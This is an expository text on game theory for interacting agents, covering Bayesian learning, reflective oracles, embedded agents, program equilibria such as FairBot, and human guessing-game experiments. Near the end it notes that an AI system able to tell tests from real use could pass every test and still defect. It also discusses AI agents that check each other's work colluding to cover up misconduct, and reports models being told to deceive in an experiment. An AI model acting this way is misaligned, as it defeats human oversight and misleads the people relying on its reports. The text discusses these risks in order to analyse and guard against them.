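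An agent can learn quickly even if it gives the true strategy only a tiny prior probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a general bound on the expected total loss from not knowing the true strategy. Over the whole infinite game, this loss is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is the prior probability of the true strategy. One bit is the loss from giving probability ½ to something that then happens. For Ann the bound is 6.6 bits, a little less than the loss from seven such forecasts.

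Kalai and Lehrer's players must know their own payoffs and see every move, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs, rationality or conjectures. Their forecasts become accurate only for the course the game actually takes. If Ann never chooses action B, she may always be wrong about how Bob would react to it. In a repeated game where everyone sees every move, such mistakes don't stop the players from playing almost as they would in some true Nash equilibrium, or a close approximation to one.

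### Priors that exclude the opponent

Reasonable priors often fail to give the truth "some positive probability". Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies every day and care only about the current round. Ann wins if the coins match. Each believes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias, and starts out treating every bias as equally likely. After *n* rounds in which the other has shown heads *h* times, each forecasts heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To settle ties, suppose Ann slightly prefers winning with heads and Bob slightly prefers winning with tails.

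| Round | Ann's forecast that Bob shows heads | Bob's forecast that Ann shows heads | Ann shows | Bob shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | tails | tails |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | tails | tails |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | tails | heads |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | tails | heads |
| 6 | 3/7 | 2/7 | tails | heads |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/4 | heads | heads |

In round 6, Ann gives heads a probability of 3/7, but Bob is certain to show heads. He looks at her record and picks the better side, while her prior covers only coins with a fixed bias. Her prior therefore excludes his strategy, and his prior excludes hers for the same reason, so neither learns to predict the other's next move, however many rounds they play. Over a long game, each will still show heads about half the time, so an observer who only counted heads and tails would think they were playing the equilibrium.

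*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses a prior of this kind to explain an earlier result. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that the problem is common. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough to satisfy a condition called neutrality, each player's best response is a strategy that the other player was certain would not occur.

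Foster and Young then proved a stronger result that does not depend on the players' priors, or even on their being Bayesian. Suppose Bob predicts, by whatever method, that Ann will play heads with probability 0.127. He is then willing to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. If his payoffs contain small random amounts that only he knows, the chance of an exact tie is zero. He could have reached only finitely many predictions by this point, so the chance that any of them produces a tie is also zero. Both players therefore choose one side for certain. But in matching pennies, one player always does better by switching, so at least one must have predicted badly.

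The full proof also covers players who care about the future. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. If the payoffs are shifted by small random amounts, private to each player, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but rational players in these games almost never meet its condition.

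Prediction is less of a problem at the tunnel. If Ann predicts that Bob will choose A, she has a reason to choose A herself, which gives Bob a reason to do what she predicted. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. This weaker condition can hold in many games to which Nachbar's result applies, including coordination games. So the impossibility results matter most where someone gains by being unpredictable, and much less for conventions.

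Adding a missing strategy to a prior may not repair it. If Ann's strategy isn't in Bob's prior, he can add it, but his best response may then change to one that isn't in her prior. If she adds that, her own best response may change, and so on. They need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to every prior over it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. The best response to any prior over this set is also in the set. Adding tit-for-tat destroys this property. For example, if a patient player defects and the other defects in response, the first may want to cooperate again in case the other is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged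 set does so.

### Beliefs that no model can contain

A more ambitious repair would start from a model that contains every possible belief, so that nothing could be missing. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, show that no such model exists. They call a belief an assumption if it is a player's strongest belief, one that implies everything else the player believes. Their paradox is this combination of beliefs:

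> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him describes her correctly, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not believe it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him describes her incorrectly, so she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so this combination of beliefs is impossible.

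The formal theorem applies when players can describe each other's beliefs in first-order logic, which uses words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some". Every model of their beliefs then has a hole, meaning a statement that could be true of one player but that the other player never assumes. In every model, at least one of six short statements is a hole, and one of the six is "Bob rules out nothing".

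Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem means that "a model of everything the other player might believe" makes sense only relative to some restricted language. They show that complete models exist for more limited languages, including one without "not". The universal type space is consistent with the theorem because its construction restricts which sets of types a belief can be about. The theorem also doesn't rule out any of the beliefs used in earlier examples.

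### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that returns answers no program could compute. The best-known, the halting oracle, determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. It is little use to Ann and Bob because a player with a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the other player's oracle can't answer questions about that player.

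Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Given a program and a number *p*, the oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return either value and may choose at random.

The oracle avoids paradoxes by randomising. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always returned 0, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle returns 1 and 0 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the rule allows either answer.

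The same thing happens in matching pennies. Ann shows heads if the oracle indicates that Bob is more likely to show heads than tails, and Bob shows the opposite of what it indicates about her. If the oracle's answers made Ann certain to show heads, Bob would show tails, and the answer Ann received would be wrong. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads with probability ½, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

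Three kinds of oracle are therefore possible at the tunnel, one for each of the game's equilibria. Since Ann and Bob use the same oracle, they have in effect already settled which equilibrium to play. Reflective oracles show that agents can predict each other without contradiction, but don't explain how the agents arrive at a particular convention.

Leike and colleagues extended the method to agents that interact repeatedly. They constructed a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to a broad range of priors over the set. Such a prior can have a grain of truth even when the agent faces others as powerful as itself. However, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), an extended version of their paper, acknowledges that the original did not state or prove the solution entirely correctly.

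A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents don't know the rules of their world. An agent that wrongly believes an action would be disastrous never tries it, so it never discovers its mistake. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable world, even if they don't know its rules at the start.

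### Agents that predict themselves

Most of the agents described so far are what Meulemans and colleagues call decoupled. A decoupled agent has beliefs about its environment, which may contain other agents, but treats its own policy as outside that environment. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's own policy and everything it interacts with. It therefore uses one model to predict both what it will see and what it will do. Predicting its own actions is called self-prediction.

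Self-prediction can make planning easier. An agent can look one step ahead and assume that afterwards it will act as its self-model predicts, instead of working out every future decision. As the self-model learns to predict these one-step choices, looking one step ahead amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. For this to converge to full planning, the self-model has to satisfy a technical condition. Nobody has proved that any particular set of models satisfies it. Agents that explicitly plan further ahead as they go don't need this condition.

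A bigger difference is that an embedded agent learns from its own actions. A decoupled Ann updates her beliefs only when she sees what Bob does, while an embedded Ann also updates them when she acts. If she thinks Bob may resemble her, her own action is evidence about his. Meulemans and colleagues call such resemblances functional similarities. They can arise because two agents have a common origin, such as two AI systems running on the same underlying model, or because both have found the same solution to a similar problem.

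To measure the similarity in a given universe, Meulemans and colleagues divide the probability the agent gives to its own policy and the environment occurring together by the product of their separate probabilities, then take the logarithm. For example, suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob is her copy and a 50% chance that he is unrelated to her. Before deciding, she thinks she and an unrelated player are each equally likely to cooperate or defect. The probability that both Ann and Bob cooperate is then ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = ⅜. If their policies were independent, it would be ¼. The ratio is 1.5, and its logarithm to base 2 is about 0.58 bits. Once Ann cooperates, the probability that Bob does too rises from ½ to ⅜ ÷ ½ = ¾.

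### The twin prisoner's dilemma

This change in probability can reverse the usual advice for the prisoner's dilemma. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. More generally, let *q* be the probability that the other player acts as Ann does, whichever action she takes. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she expects

- 3*q* from cooperating, and
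- *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q* from defecting.

Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, or when *q* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). Against an exact copy, *q* is 1, so Ann gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. In the example with a 50% chance of a copy, *q* is ¾, so she expects 2.25 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. If the chance of a copy were below 3/7, she would do better to defect.

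### Equilibria for embedded agents

A Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player considers changing her strategy, the others keep theirs the same. Meulemans and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with two concepts that do not rely on this assumption.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal about the others. Those beliefs must also match what happens in the game. But if Ann always cooperates, she never finds out what Bob would do if she defected. The definition treats her belief about this as the limit of beliefs in which she defects with smaller and smaller probability. Suppose she thinks that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε becomes, she believes that if she defects, Bob does too. She therefore cooperates, and if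 Bob reasons the same way, both cooperate, as they expected.

In an embedded equilibrium, shared knowledge replaces these private beliefs about untested actions. All the agents know one another's policies and a probability distribution over how those policies might depend on each other. If this distribution treats the policies as independent, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. If it implies that the policies always match, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium too. The distribution comes from outside the theory, for example from the agents' genes or from a designer who made them copies. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but not every subjective equilibrium is embedded.

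Neither concept is a correlated equilibrium, because an embedded agent may suppose that its copy's action would change with its own. In a correlated equilibrium like the traffic light, a driver who considers running a red light doesn't suppose that the other driver would stop as a result.

Meulemans and colleagues' main convergence theorem extends Kalai and Lehrer's to embedded agents. It assumes that

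- the game repeats for ever, and every agent sees all the actions and knows its own payoffs;
- each agent's prior gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself (a grain of truth);
- no agent rules out any sequence of actions in advance (a "grain of uncertainty"); and
- each agent plays an exact best response to its beliefs, taking the whole future into account.

For any ε, there is then a time after which the agents are, with probability above 1 − ε, in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their beliefs may be off by up to ε. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. When agents treat their own policies as independent of the others', the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

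The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and care only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical, but each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself. They start by defecting, and every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. With these payoffs, they switch to permanent cooperation as soon as they think this is more likely than not.

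Suppose each agent starts with probability α = 0.2 that the other player is a copy of itself, and thinks an unrelated player would defect in all of the first three rounds with probability 0.2. After three rounds of mutual defection, the odds favour a copy by 0.2 to 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), so the agents cooperate from the fourth round on, provided the odds were still against a copy after two rounds. But if they begin with too little belief in copies, or too much in players who always defect, they defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

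Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high α is reasonable. A universe with two identical agents needs a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple explanations will favour copies. This argument works best for copies of the same program, and gives much less reason to expect that two people, or systems from different companies, will make the same choice in a particular game.

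### Evidence or cause?

The calculation with *q* relies on evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. Here *q* is both the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann cooperates and the probability that he defects given that she defects.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Ann's choice does not affect Bob's, so he cooperates with the same probability *c* whatever she does. He then matches her with probability *c* if she cooperates and 1 − *c* if she defects. These probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot both equal a *q* above 5/7. Defecting gives her an expected payoff 1 + *c* higher than cooperating, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

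The case for the causal view is that Ann does better by defecting whatever Bob does. A friend who wished Ann well and could see Bob's choice would tell her to defect in either case, and it seems odd for her to ignore advice she knows she would get. Treating an action as evidence can also mislead. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a liking for chewing gum, and gum itself is harmless. Chewing gum would be a sign of the disease, but giving it up would not prevent the disease. Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that someone who already knows she likes gum learns nothing more about her genes by chewing it.

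The case for the evidential view is that exact copies cannot choose different actions, so Ann can never get the 5 for defecting while Bob cooperates. Pairs that reason evidentially get 3 each, and pairs that reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can accept these figures and reply that they show the benefit of being a certain kind of agent, not of cooperating when one cannot affect the other's choice. The two sides disagree about what Ann is choosing. The causal argument is hard to resist if she controls only her own action, but if her decision is better described as the result of a procedure that both copies run, it makes little sense to hold Bob's action fixed while hers changes.

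Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on evidential decision theory because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and are hard to adapt to causal interventions. Neither reason shows that the evidential answer is the rational one. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents also use reflective oracles but reason causally, and they would defect against copies of themselves.

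Cooperation alone doesn't show which kind of reasoning an agent uses. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that takes seriously the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. This agent cooperates because it thinks its own cooperation causes the other player's. That causal belief is false, but with the right prior the agent cooperates just as an embedded agent does.

### What remains idealised

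Nobody can build these agents exactly as the theory describes, because reflective oracles are not computable. Leike and colleagues showed that some are "limit computable", which means a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the oracle's answers. But no general method can determine how close the current approximation is.

The problem predates reflective oracles and already arises with AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior over all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI itself is not computable, so when two AIXI agents meet, neither one's prior includes the other. Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap for embedded agents, either with reflective oracles or with a new "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can make consistent forecasts about universes whose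 agents use the same predictor. They prove that this inductor exists, but the proof doesn't provide a practical way to run it.

According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), reflective oracles let an agent reason about other agents just as it reasons about the rest of its environment, but the approach still has major limitations. One obvious limitation is that it assumes agents have unlimited time to think. A real agent has to act before it has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, including what they imply about its own next move.

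The convergence results also weaken outside simple repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their own rewards, any set of policies without randomness can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never test this. Such agents would need to explore deliberately, but how to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to embedded agents is still an open question.

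Language models resemble embedded agents in that a single model can predict both an agent's actions and its observations. This has inspired a training method for artificial agents, and researchers have also tested how language models play when told that they face a copy of themselves. But a language model has no explicit prior over universes, so the theorems don't establish that it will cooperate with its copy, or even predict the copy's actions correctly.

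## Theory and trial: players that can read each other's programs

Until now, Ann has had to predict Bob from his past moves or by guessing that he resembles her. She would have better evidence if she could read the procedure he uses to decide. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied these games in 2004 and called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a program equilibrium.

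### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, they each get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch. In the ordinary game, he could defect without affecting Ann's action.

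Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a "folk theorem", which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) take as their benchmark in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Under this theorem, a combination of expected payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, and if it gives each player at least as much as she could get when the others try to keep her payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. So does an arrangement in which Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 4. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible, but Ann and Bob still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

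CliqueBot also breaks easily. If Bob renames a variable or adds a blank line, the two programs no longer match and both defect, even though they follow the same rule. Ann could give her program a list of acceptable variants, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

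When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Each looks for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it, so the search seems bound to go round in circles until both programs give up and defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what the programs would do, and about 95% predicted defection.

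Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

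Let X stand for "Ann's FairBot cooperates" and Y for "Bob's FairBot cooperates".

1. By the definition of FairBot, if there is a proof of Y, then X is true, and if there is a proof of X, then Y is true.
2. A proof of "X and Y" would give a proof of each. So if there is a proof of "X and Y", then X and Y are both true.
3. The system can prove step 2, because it follows from the two programs' code and elementary facts about proofs.
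4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "X and Y". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem holds in this case, using the sentence S, "If there is a proof of this sentence, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check it, and S together with the fact that S has a proof implies that both cooperate. Each program then has the proof it was looking for, so both cooperate. This shows that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what S claims. The argument is therefore a proof of S, so both programs cooperate.

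Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and even use somewhat different axioms, and still cooperate. Strictly speaking, this FairBot isn't a program, since it may have to look through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that a version that only considers proofs up to some fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Trying every possible string of characters would take far too long, but a program could start with proofs likely to work. Critch and colleagues note that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if the proof of mutual cooperation came first on the list.

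FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test, cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against programs that always cooperate. The second test needs a stronger set of axioms, because proving that FairBot defects means proving that FairBot's search will fail.

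### Small changes to the rule

FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A seemingly more cooperative program, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. A proof of mutual defection would make itself true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Critch and colleagues suggest that the result may also apply to institutions. An organisation about to open its records to a partner might do better with the policy "we cooperate once we know they will" than with "we cooperate unless we learn they won't".

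They could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for one proof system, in which "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

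Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects". The paper gives cooperation as the outcome against an unconditional cooperator, but the program defects against everyone. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

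Experts can get a four-line program wrong, so designers of larger ones need a way to check their reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Some match-ups are still undecided. One program may cooperate only because its search fails, and the other then needs a proof that the search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same length limit.

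### Cooperation by simulation

Ann's program could run Bob's to see what it does, instead of proving something about it. But if his program also runs hers, neither finishes, as with the two programs playing matching pennies. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

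When two of these programs meet, Ann's may run Bob's, which may run hers, and so on, but each program in the chain has a chance ε of ending it. The chance that the chain is longer than *n* programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The average length *L* is one for the first program plus, with probability 1 − ε, another chain of the same average length, so *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L* and *L* = 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average chain has 20 programs, and fewer than 1% of chains have more than 100. The last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so Ann and Bob always cooperate.

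A program that always defects would get 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. When ε is 0.05, that averages 1.2, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Lowering ε makes this rarer but lengthens the simulations.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a simulating program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates outright. FairBot can prove this, so again, a proof that the simulating program cooperates would lead FairBot to cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate too. Ann and Bob can therefore cooperate without having agreed on a method, though CliqueBot still defects against both programs.

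Simulation is more practical than proof when the other program is a large neural network. Proving anything about such a network may be impossible, but Ann's program can still run the network if it has a complete copy and enough computing power.

### Three or more players

Suppose Carol joins the game, and each program simulates both of the others. With ε at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit. Ann's program could simulate just one player, chosen at random, but if it sees Bob defect, it can't tell whether he defected first or was punishing Carol. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which the difference matters, because Ann can punish only one of the two, and punishing one benefits the other.

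Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes the simulation depth for all of them at once, and each program simulates all the others at smaller depths. Ann's program then gets something like the record of a repeated game, which shows who defected first. With shared random numbers, simulating programs can achieve any payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets more than her minimum.

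Shared random numbers let the programs coordinate, as the traffic light did for the drivers. Without these numbers, a weaker version still sustains cooperation in Cooper and colleagues' example, but they prove that simulation alone can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Language models that write strategies as code

Before language models, programs were bad at analysing arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

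Language models do better, at least on simple questions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. A smaller model, Mistral Small, improved from 40% to 80% when told to reason step by step. All the models did worse on strategies that use randomness. However, these strategies respond only to the other player's moves, never to its code, so the test leaves out the hardest part of a program game.

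In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Between stages, each copy could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The copies told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents.

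The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to each other, and another language model, acting as judge, classed only about 10% of later strategic changes as unrelated to the opponent's last program. But in the prisoner's dilemma their programs became simpler and more like tit-for-tat, which depends only on past moves. Since the game was repeated, the programs could cooperate without reading code. The experiment therefore shows that models can adapt to code they have read, but it is weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation.

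Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive models could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The plain payoff-maximisers always took over in that game.

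### Strategies written in prose

If a language model interprets the strategies, players can write them in ordinary language instead of code. In Glass's game, one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. Extra units were worth less to a player who already had many, so the recipient gained about five times as much from a share as the dictator lost by sharing.

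Mirror, which shares if the recipient would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes scored 40.4. Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions. One agreed with the first model on 79 of them, and the other on 78.

Two strategies that reward cooperation punished each other because they follow different norms for treating players who are too generous. "Cooperation coalition" takes from selfish players and from players who are generous to them, on the grounds that such generosity keeps selfishness profitable. "Chivalry" treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. The coalition would take from someone who always shares, so Chivalry takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from Chivalry too.

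When Mirror plays Mirror, its text is consistent with either sharing or taking. Löb's theorem settles the same question for FairBot, but here the language model settles it, and its output was sharing because it interpreted reciprocity as cooperative. One model interprets both documents, much as reflective oracles give agents a shared source of answers. The close agreement among three models suggests that players using separate models might often get the same interpretation, at least for nine short documents that nobody wrote to mislead the models.

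### Real agents are seldom so transparent

Most agents can't read each other's code, and reading it might not help them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network's policy consists of millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent. They instead have a language model write the policy as ordinary code and revise it in response to the other player's code. The method worked in several coordination games and a simple foraging task. The other player can read the submitted program but not the model that wrote it, and still needs assurance that the submitted program is the one that will run.

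Programs can sometimes cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, each of which received only a probability distribution over which program it was facing. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated if it assigned at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full information. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every population reached it. Programs that required only 50% probability needed much less information, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The sharp change between 47% and 48% depends on this set of programs and on an assumption about the undecided match-ups.

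The content of the information players have about each other's programs matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only pure-strategy outcomes are those of the ordinary game. Testing an AI system has this weakness if the system can tell a test from real use, because it can then pass every test and still defect in real use.

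Cooperation between agents can also be harmful. If a company has two AI agents check each other's work, each might gain by reporting the other's misconduct, even though both would be better off if neither reported than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means covering up for each other. Making the agents more transparent to each other could then help them collude, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control what such agents can learn about one another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour readable programs, partly because regulators and security teams can inspect them. Designers can achieve both aims if human overseers can read the agents' programs but the agents can't read each other's. Publishing the code for everyone would let the agents read it too.

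## Experiments on people: how far they reason about others

People can't read each other's source code, so Ann and Bob at the tunnel must rely on what they know about the situation and other people. Since the 1990s, economists and psychologists have run experiments to find out how many steps ahead people think in such situations. Designers now build the resulting models into artificial agents, and researchers judge language models against the human scores.

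### Two-thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 marks (about $13). The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If everybody sees this, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and the argument repeats down to 0, the number everyone chooses in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

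A level-k model assumes that people stop after a few steps. Level-0 players don't reason about others, and a level-*k* player believes that everyone else is at level *k* − 1. If *a*(*k*) is the action at level *k* and BR is the best response, then

*a*(*k*) = BR(*a*(*k* − 1)).

Random guesses average 50, so Nagel used 50 as the level-0 guess. If we ignore a player's own small effect on the average, a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

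None of the 67 people who played this version chose 0 in the first round, and the average guess was 36.7. Almost half the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The target was about 25, so level-2 players did well, but anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. In one group, the median guess fell from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. The guesses were approaching the equilibrium, but Nagel found no sign that the players were reasoning more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps. Most changes fit a simpler rule, where players who had guessed too high chose a smaller proportion of the last average next time, and those who had guessed too low chose a larger one.

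### Cognitive hierarchy

A level-2 player in this model is certain that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to believe about a room full of different people. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players at each level expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = exp(−τ) × τᵏ / *k*!,

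where τ is the average number of steps. A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. The share she assigns to a lower level *h* is therefore

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)].

If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7.

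| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of data from guessing games, each with 14 to 7,884 participants. The mean estimate was 1.61 and the median 1.30. The median of 60 estimates from other kinds of games was 1.55, and the model fitted every group of games better than Nash equilibrium did.

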